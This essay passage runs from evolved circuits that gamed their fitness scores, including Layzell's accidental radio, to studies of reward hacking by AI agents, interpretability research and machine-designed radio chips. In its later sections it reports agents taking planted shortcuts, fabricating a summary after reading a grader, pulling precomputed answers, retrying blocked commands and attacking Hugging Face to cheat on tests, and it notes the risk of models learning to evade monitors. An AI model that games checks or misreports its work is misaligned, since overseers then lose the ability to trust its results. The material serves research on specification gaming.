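Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate. In preliminary experiments Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore gave some credit for any output signal, even noise. The score for an output above 60 Hz was:

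fitness = a + k × (f<sub>min</sub> / f<sub>max</sub>) × (f<sub>target</sub> − | f<sub>target</sub> − f |)

Here a is the output's amplitude and f is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken within 2 milliseconds. The lowest and highest frequencies among those samples are f<sub>min</sub> and f<sub>max</sub>, f<sub>target</sub> is 25 kHz, and k is a constant. A steady 25 kHz signal receives the maximum score from the second part of the formula. A signal whose frequency varied evenly between 20 and 25 kHz would still receive 72 per cent of that maximum.

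At 60 Hz or below, the score counted only amplitude. Layzell chose this limit so that mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain, would not be mistaken for oscillation. He had foreseen that a circuit might pick up a stray signal, but he had guarded against only this source.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1 per cent of the target and amplitudes of at least 100 millivolts. They were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency.

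Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they weren't oscillating stably. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Over 2 milliseconds, the signals were steady enough to earn a good score.

The circuits used the motherboard's copper tracks as an aerial to pick up radio signals. The tracks were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which allowed a very faint signal to affect the circuit. When somebody brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or was earthed.

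The hand test shows that the circuits were extremely sensitive to their surroundings, as a receiver has to be, but it doesn't identify the source of the signal. Bird and Layzell wrote only that the circuits seemed to have amplified radio signals, and they reported no test with the computers switched off. Their explanation is still very plausible, because the circuits had an aerial and an amplifier and were near computers.

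Layzell had created the loophole by rewarding amplification to get the search started. Thompson had faced a similar problem when he replaced his pass-or-fail measurements with more sensitive ones, which also picked up the integrator's error. In both experiments the score had to reward partial success, and the experimenter had to define partial success before seeing any examples of it.

### Oscillators that depended on the laboratory

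A few of the real oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again when the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuits depended on an initial electrical charge that only this order produced.

Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a connection to 0 volts, and they stopped working when Layzell unplugged it. A simulated circuit worked once he represented the oscilloscope as a resistor, which confirmed the explanation.

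These circuits did what Layzell had asked for under the conditions in which they had evolved. They were fragile, though more varied tests might have made them less so. But the radio took its signal from somebody else's computer, so it would have been useless as an oscillator even if it had never broken down.

Bird and Layzell nevertheless considered the radio a success of another kind, because nobody had given the circuit a sensor for radio waves and evolution had in effect built one. They knew of only one earlier device like it, which Gordon Pask had demonstrated in 1958. Pask put electrodes in a solution of ferrous sulphate, where threads of iron grew between them, and rewarded useful behaviour with more current. In about half a day he trained the device to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

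They argued that a simulation could not produce a new sensor in this way, because its programmer has to decide in advance which signals can affect the circuit. But evolution can also exploit errors in a simulation. When Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, his simulator sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero, so a controller that braked far too hard could get a perfect score for gentle braking.

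### How the cases reached the AI safety literature

Feldt's experiment is one of the 32 anecdotes that Joel Lehman and colleagues published in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Researchers had mostly shared such stories by word of mouth, so the organisers asked for first-hand accounts and received 90 submissions. They sorted their selections into four categories: misspecified fitness functions, exploited bugs, results that exceeded expectations, and similarities to biology.

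Several of the misspecified fitness functions involve GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution. Researchers tested its repairs to a faulty sorting program by checking whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the test was written, every candidate then got a perfect score.

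In an experiment by Charles Ofria, self-copying programs evolved ways to pass a test meant to remove them. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured every mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that were faster than their parents. The copying rate eventually rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the inputs match those of the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the programs evolved to perform them only some of the time, so some of the programs still passed the test.

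The collection shows that such cases occur in very different systems, but not how often they occur, because its organisers asked for surprises and then chose the best ones. Lehman and colleagues connected these cases with AI safety, where researchers were already worried about reward functions that look sensible but have perverse results.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, combined several existing lists of such cases into one, which she announced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She wanted clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a 2024 copy of her list, includes many of Lehman's anecdotes alongside cases from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In one case, a boat in a racing game keeps circling to hit the same targets and never finishes the race.

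The list includes both Sussex circuits. Its entry on the radio says the algorithm made a radio instead of an oscillator, but leaves out the ten runs that did produce oscillators. The entry on Thompson's circuit says that the circuit needed a disconnected logic gate to work and exploited peculiarities of the hardware. Lehman and colleagues had put the same circuit under the heading "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions".

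By Krakovna's own definition, Lehman and colleagues were right. The circuit achieved the intended outcome, so it wasn't a hack. Thompson had asked only for a circuit that worked on his chip. That weakens one possible defense of the entry, which is that any engineer would want a circuit that also works on other chips.

The mistake makes a circuit that is merely hard to understand look like one that exploited a loophole in its score. Thompson's circuit was very hard to understand but did its job, unlike GenProg's empty list, which is useless despite being easy to understand. Understanding how a design works can help expose a loophole, but GenProg's users and Layzell found theirs by looking at what the design did.

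### How often AI models do it

Researchers can now measure how often AI models exploit a flawed score, which is often called reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs on their own. Each agent had to write a program that predicted one column of a table from 50 others. The agent could check the program's score on a public test set any number of times. The researchers then also scored the final program on hidden data.

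They planted a shortcut in each of three tasks that would raise the public score but not the hidden one:

| Task | Planted shortcut | Why it fails on hidden data | Runs judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a number for rows that share sources | look up the average for a row's source | the sources are new | 82.5% |
| Predict a number for unlabelled rows | copy the answer from a nearly identical training row | there are no near-copies | 72.5% |
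| Predict coin flips | fit the program to the public answers | the flips are new | 16.3% |

The first two tasks also contained a real pattern that a program could learn legitimately. The coin flips had no pattern, so the right response was to report that nothing worked better than guessing.

Each agent had 180 runs. Two AI judges classified 57.1 per cent of all runs as reward hacking. The rates ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low figure is partly misleading, because Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. The judges belonged to the same model families as some of the agents, but a third judge from an unrelated family gave an overall figure of 59.5 per cent.

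In half of the runs, the instructions only asked for the best score, so it is debatable whether looking up a source's average was cheating. A shop predicting what its regular customers will spend would do the same, and nobody had told the agents that the hidden data came from new sources. In the other half, the instructions warned against this shortcut and others. The rate was still 54.0 per cent, down from 60.2, which is much stronger evidence that the agents were doing something they had reason to know was unwanted. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent, while four agents showed no significant change.

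In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for a cause of specification gaming. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model had to complete several short tasks, including summarising an article, but the article's file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary.

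The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of specification gaming rose in all four, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used coding problems.

Some of this increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the complicated tasks to have a chance to cheat. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the later models had been rewarded for similar exploits in training or had picked up a style of reasoning that led to them.

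The evidence on whether stronger models cheat more is mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and stronger models generally passed more of them. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites another benchmark on which more capable models cheated less. Frequent cheating can also make a model's ability hard to measure. The Decoder reports that estimates of how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how the testers treated its cheating.

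### A model that can read the test

Genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning both strengthen whatever scores well, but the score is only a stand-in for what somebody wants. This weakness let Thompson's copying circuits, Layzell's radios and the boat in the racing game score well in unintended ways.

Unlike the evolutionary experiments, the recent tests of AI models did not use scores to select the models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation. Cheating is therefore evidence of what the model learned in training. A genetic algorithm can find a loophole only through random changes, whereas a model can read the scoring program during the test and find one directly.

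A model can also represent what its user wants. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the boat-racing program couldn't know it was cheating because it had no idea what the game was about. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, but o3 planned instead to find the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated. METR asked it ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits were what the user intended, so it didn't always recognise them as cheating.

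Prasad and colleagues found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88 per cent of the runs that both judges had classified as reward hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually described the shortcut as a successful strategy and questioned it in only 1.1 per cent of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7 per cent and submitted the result anyway.

Models understand instructions, so people can ask them not to cheat, which would have been pointless with a genetic algorithm. This sometimes works. In one setting, models had been recording invalid sales to meet a quota, and the rate of cheating fell almost to zero when Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told them not to use that exploit. Naming the exploit helped much less in the coding settings, and outside an experiment nobody can list every exploit in advance.

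Experimenters could usually prevent GenProg's unintended solutions by correcting the score or forbidding certain behaviour. When one loophole is closed, an AI agent may look for another in the same run. Rogero describes agents that tried other commands after their developers blocked certain actions on the code-sharing website GitHub. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

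METR warns against penalising a model during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Ofria's programs had already done something similar without understanding the test. METR suggests instead using the monitor to find the loophole and then correcting the score, as Thompson did with his constants.

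## How far the comparison with trained neural networks holds

Writers on AI risk were citing the Sussex circuits years before any language model could read the test it was being given. The best-known example is a box in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) titled "Strange solutions from blind search". The box is in chapter 10 and covers both the tone discriminator and the radio, although How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* describes it as a passing reference in the opening chapters.

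Bostrom was arguing against the idea that an AI would be safe if it were only a tool that searched for solutions to problems. A powerful search might meet its specification in a way that defeats the specification's purpose. The evolved radio is a fair example of this, but the tone discriminator only shows that a search can find a surprising method.

Most of Bostrom's facts are right. He reports that the tone discriminator had no clock and that the researchers thought a human design would be ten to a hundred times larger, which matches what Thompson told Taubes. He attributes the disconnected cells' influence to side effects such as electromagnetic coupling, which Thompson had suggested but not measured.

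The end of the box is less accurate. Bostrom writes that other circuits sensed whether an oscilloscope was monitoring them or a soldering iron was plugged in. Bird and Layzell reported that some circuits stopped working when somebody unplugged one of these devices, which doesn't show that the circuits sensed anything. The difference matters in a book about AI because a reader could easily take these circuits for an early example of a machine detecting that people are watching it.

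*Rich domain* is an unfinished note from Arbital, a site where Yudkowsky published much of his work on AI alignment. It mentions an algorithm that "used transistors to form a radio to form a clock circuit". This is a loose description of the radio experiment, since a clock needs an oscillator but the radio's output was far too unsteady for a clock. The note uses the example to argue that almost anything in the physical world can affect anything else, so people shouldn't assume they have listed all of a clever machine's options. The experiment supports this well, because Layzell had guarded against mains hum but the circuit picked up radio waves instead.

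Yudkowsky has relied more on natural evolution. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he points out that natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, yet people don't explicitly pursue that goal. He concludes that training a machine on an exact score doesn't ensure that it will pursue that score in new situations. Thompson's circuit can't be evidence for this because it had no goals.

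Natural selection is also an imperfect model of training. It acts on genes, which set up a brain that then learns for a lifetime, much as de Garis's genotypes contained instructions for growing a network. Training adjusts the network's weights directly. This difference weakens the analogy, though in training, too, the weights are evaluated only by the behaviour they produce.

### A slope for every weight

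Thompson's circuit and a modern language model have these similarities and differences:

| | Thompson's circuit | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Guide to improvement | one fitness score | one measure of error, and later a reward |
| How the settings change | random changes, then selection | small calculated adjustments |
| Size | 1,800 bits | often hundreds of billions of weights |
| Access to the inside | partial, and measuring could disturb it | complete for anyone who has the weights |
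| Copies | worse on another chip | nearly identical on other hardware |
| Parts with separate functions | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

A language model reads text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, its error on one token, called the loss, is

L = −ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and if p rises to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The training program averages this over many tokens and then adjusts every weight w:

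new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The last term is the slope, or how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the step size. A procedure called backpropagation calculates the slopes for all the weights together, using roughly twice as much computation as running the network once.

Thompson's algorithm had nothing like this. To find out how each of the 1,800 bits affected one circuit's score, he would have had to flip them one at a time and run 1,800 five-second tests, which would have taken two and a half hours. Even then he would have known only the effect of each flip on its own.

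He also couldn't have calculated slopes, which requires settings that can change by tiny amounts and a formula connecting them to the output. A configuration bit is either 0 or 1, and nobody could write a formula for a circuit whose timer was an unidentified property of the silicon. Ordinary gradient training works because researchers know every operation in the network, which also lets them record any value inside it without disturbing the rest.

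Reinforcement learning, which developers often use later in training, is more like evolution because it finds good answers by trial and error and there may be no formula for the reward. But it still uses slopes to decide how to change each weight.

Neither artificial evolution nor neural network training rewards a design for being easy to explain. People choose a language model's architecture, such as the number of layers and how they connect, but not what each neuron does. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so an analyst learns little by studying them one at a time.

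In this respect a trained network is more like one of de Garis's modules, which were also fully open to inspection, than like Thompson's chip. (Different computers may round numbers slightly differently, which can occasionally change a word in the output, but this is nothing like a circuit failing because somebody opened a window.)

The biggest difference between large neural networks and Thompson's evolved circuit is size. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, that is about 6.5 trillion bits, or 3.6 billion times as many as in Thompson's genotype. Reading the weights at one per second would take almost 13,000 years.

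### Tracing one answer

Researchers have nevertheless traced some of what happens inside a language model, in a kind of work called interpretability. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

Single neurons are hard to interpret, so researchers trained a second network to imitate large parts of a language model using about 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or capital cities. To see what a feature stands for, the researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly.

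For a given prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the final answer. They dropped the weak connections, grouped similar features by hand and drew a diagram of what remained. The diagram described the imitation, so it was only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they changed the corresponding activity in the original and checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

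In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

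The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. At least in this case, the model's explanation was no substitute for examining its internal computation.

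Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful diagrams covered only part of the mechanism. Anthropic wrote at the time that a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyse.

The failures have several causes. One is that the imitation is imperfect. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues report that their best imitation of a smaller model agreed with it on the most likely next token only half the time. For each prompt they added a correction that made the two match exactly, but nobody could say what the correction represented. The method also took as given which earlier words the model drew information from, so it couldn't explain cases that depended mainly on that selection.

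Thompson and Layzell's account of the tone discriminator also did not fully explain one part, the timer, but it covered the whole task of one small circuit and let them rule out one kind of long-term failure. A diagram of how a model answers a question about Dallas does not let researchers rule out failures in its other answers.

### Clamping cells and changing features

These interventions closely resemble clamping. Switching off a feature, like clamping a cell, can show that it matters but not what it does. Researchers learn more from replacing Texas with California, because the explanation predicts a particular new answer and not just a worse one.

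The researchers also have much better experimental control than Thompson had, because they can run the same prompt twice with exactly one internal difference.

But with both methods, testing parts one at a time can miss their combined effect, as it did with the cells in the top-left corner of Thompson's circuit. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between words, and a later layer partly compensated. A researcher who tested only one layer at a time could conclude that an important layer hardly mattered.

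Compensation is harder to deal with in a large model because there are so many combinations to test. One hundred cells form 4,950 pairs, whereas 30 million features form about 450 trillion, though only a small fraction of the features are active on any one prompt.

### Changing behaviour without an explanation

Developers change a model's behaviour without first explaining it. They train the model on examples or rewards, and this often works. It is less clear whether they can correct a particular fault without causing others.

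In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

This is good evidence that people can reduce a fault without first tracing the whole mechanism behind it. It applies to failures that people have already noticed and can measure. The agents, like Thompson, needed a score to optimise, and a score can reward the wrong thing. Success with small models doesn't show that the same methods would work on the largest ones, which may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

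Training can also have effects that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. It didn't give such answers when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class on computer security.

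Within months, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) offered a partial explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found features that became more active in such models, including one associated with villainous characters. Strengthening that feature made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was also enough to restore good behaviour.

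So the explanation wasn't needed for the fix, but it was still useful because a feature like that could warn developers of a problem their test questions had missed. This is a modest version of what Thompson and Layzell wanted from analysis.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

The chips most similar to Thompson's circuit today are radio-frequency chips laid out by machine learning. They send and receive signals in phones, radar and satellite links. In a forum discussion of these chips, the user rkagerer wrote that Thompson had in a sense "kicked this off" in the 1990s.

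At very high frequencies, the shape of the metal on a chip strongly affects how signals travel through it. Engineers normally start with a familiar arrangement of standard elements and adjust the dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton argued in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) that there is no reason to believe the best designs resemble these arrangements. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum had made much the same argument about evolved circuits.

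The group trained a neural network to predict the scattering parameters of almost any flat metal pattern. These parameters describe how much of a signal entering at one connection bounces back and how much comes out at each of the others. The network's predictions replace slow electromagnetic simulations, so a search program can try far more patterns.

As a demonstration, the researchers made a power amplifier chip with a "seemingly arbitrary-looking" metal structure at its output. In tests, the chip worked from 30 to 94 GHz, a very wide range. Its measured maximum output over that range was 16.7 to 19.5 dBm (about 47 to 89 milliwatts), and its measured efficiency was 16 to 24.7 per cent.

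Some researchers combine this approach with a genetic algorithm. In *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026), the layout is a grid of 15 by 15 squares, each either metal or empty, so the genotype has 225 bits and there are about 5 × 10<sup>67</sup> possible layouts. The researchers generated about 75,000 circuits, expanded them to 600,000 training samples and trained a network that predicts a layout's behaviour in less than a millisecond. At that speed, Thompson's 250,000 tests would take about four minutes instead of two weeks. *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner* (2026) describes two amplifiers that researchers designed with the same approach, built and measured.

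In de Garis's terms this is extrinsic evolution, with a neural network as the simulator. The squares are 1.8 mm wide, so the result is closer to a circuit board than to a chip. Because the search doesn't run on physical hardware, it can't exploit the quirks of a particular piece, but it could exploit an error in the network's predictions. The designers still have to check the winning design with a full simulation or a measurement.

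The press made these designs sound more mysterious than they are. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, which takes its headline from a remark of Sengupta's, says it is unclear how the designs were produced, but his group had published the method. It is hard, though, to say why a particular pattern works so well, because no piece of it has a separate job.

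The metal pattern is much less mysterious than Thompson's timer, because its physics is well known and anyone with the right software can calculate the field at every point. It is more like Hillis's sorting programs, in which every step is visible.

Sengupta has since described the work in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes him as saying one amplifier's layout resembled "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". It also reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, and that a newer method takes about six minutes to produce a structure ready for manufacture. IEEE (2026) advertised the Spectrum article with the phrase "Freed from intelligibility and aesthetics", which resembles de Garis's writing.

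His group still wants designs that people can understand, though. Zhou, Karahan and colleagues (2026) presented a method for designing low-noise amplifiers that lets the user choose a style anywhere from "classical" to "non-intuitive". Thompson's algorithm had no such setting. If the classical designs perform almost as well, many engineers will probably prefer them, because a familiar layout is easier to check and repair.

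The designs are also getting more complicated. According to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), the earlier Princeton work used a single layer of metal, while a modern chip can have up to two dozen. The researcher Chenna now uses several layers, which makes the chips smaller and improves their performance. Princeton is leading a $10 million government and industry project to automate more of the work, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025). When the university announced the group's earlier results, Sengupta said human designers still had to correct some pitfalls.
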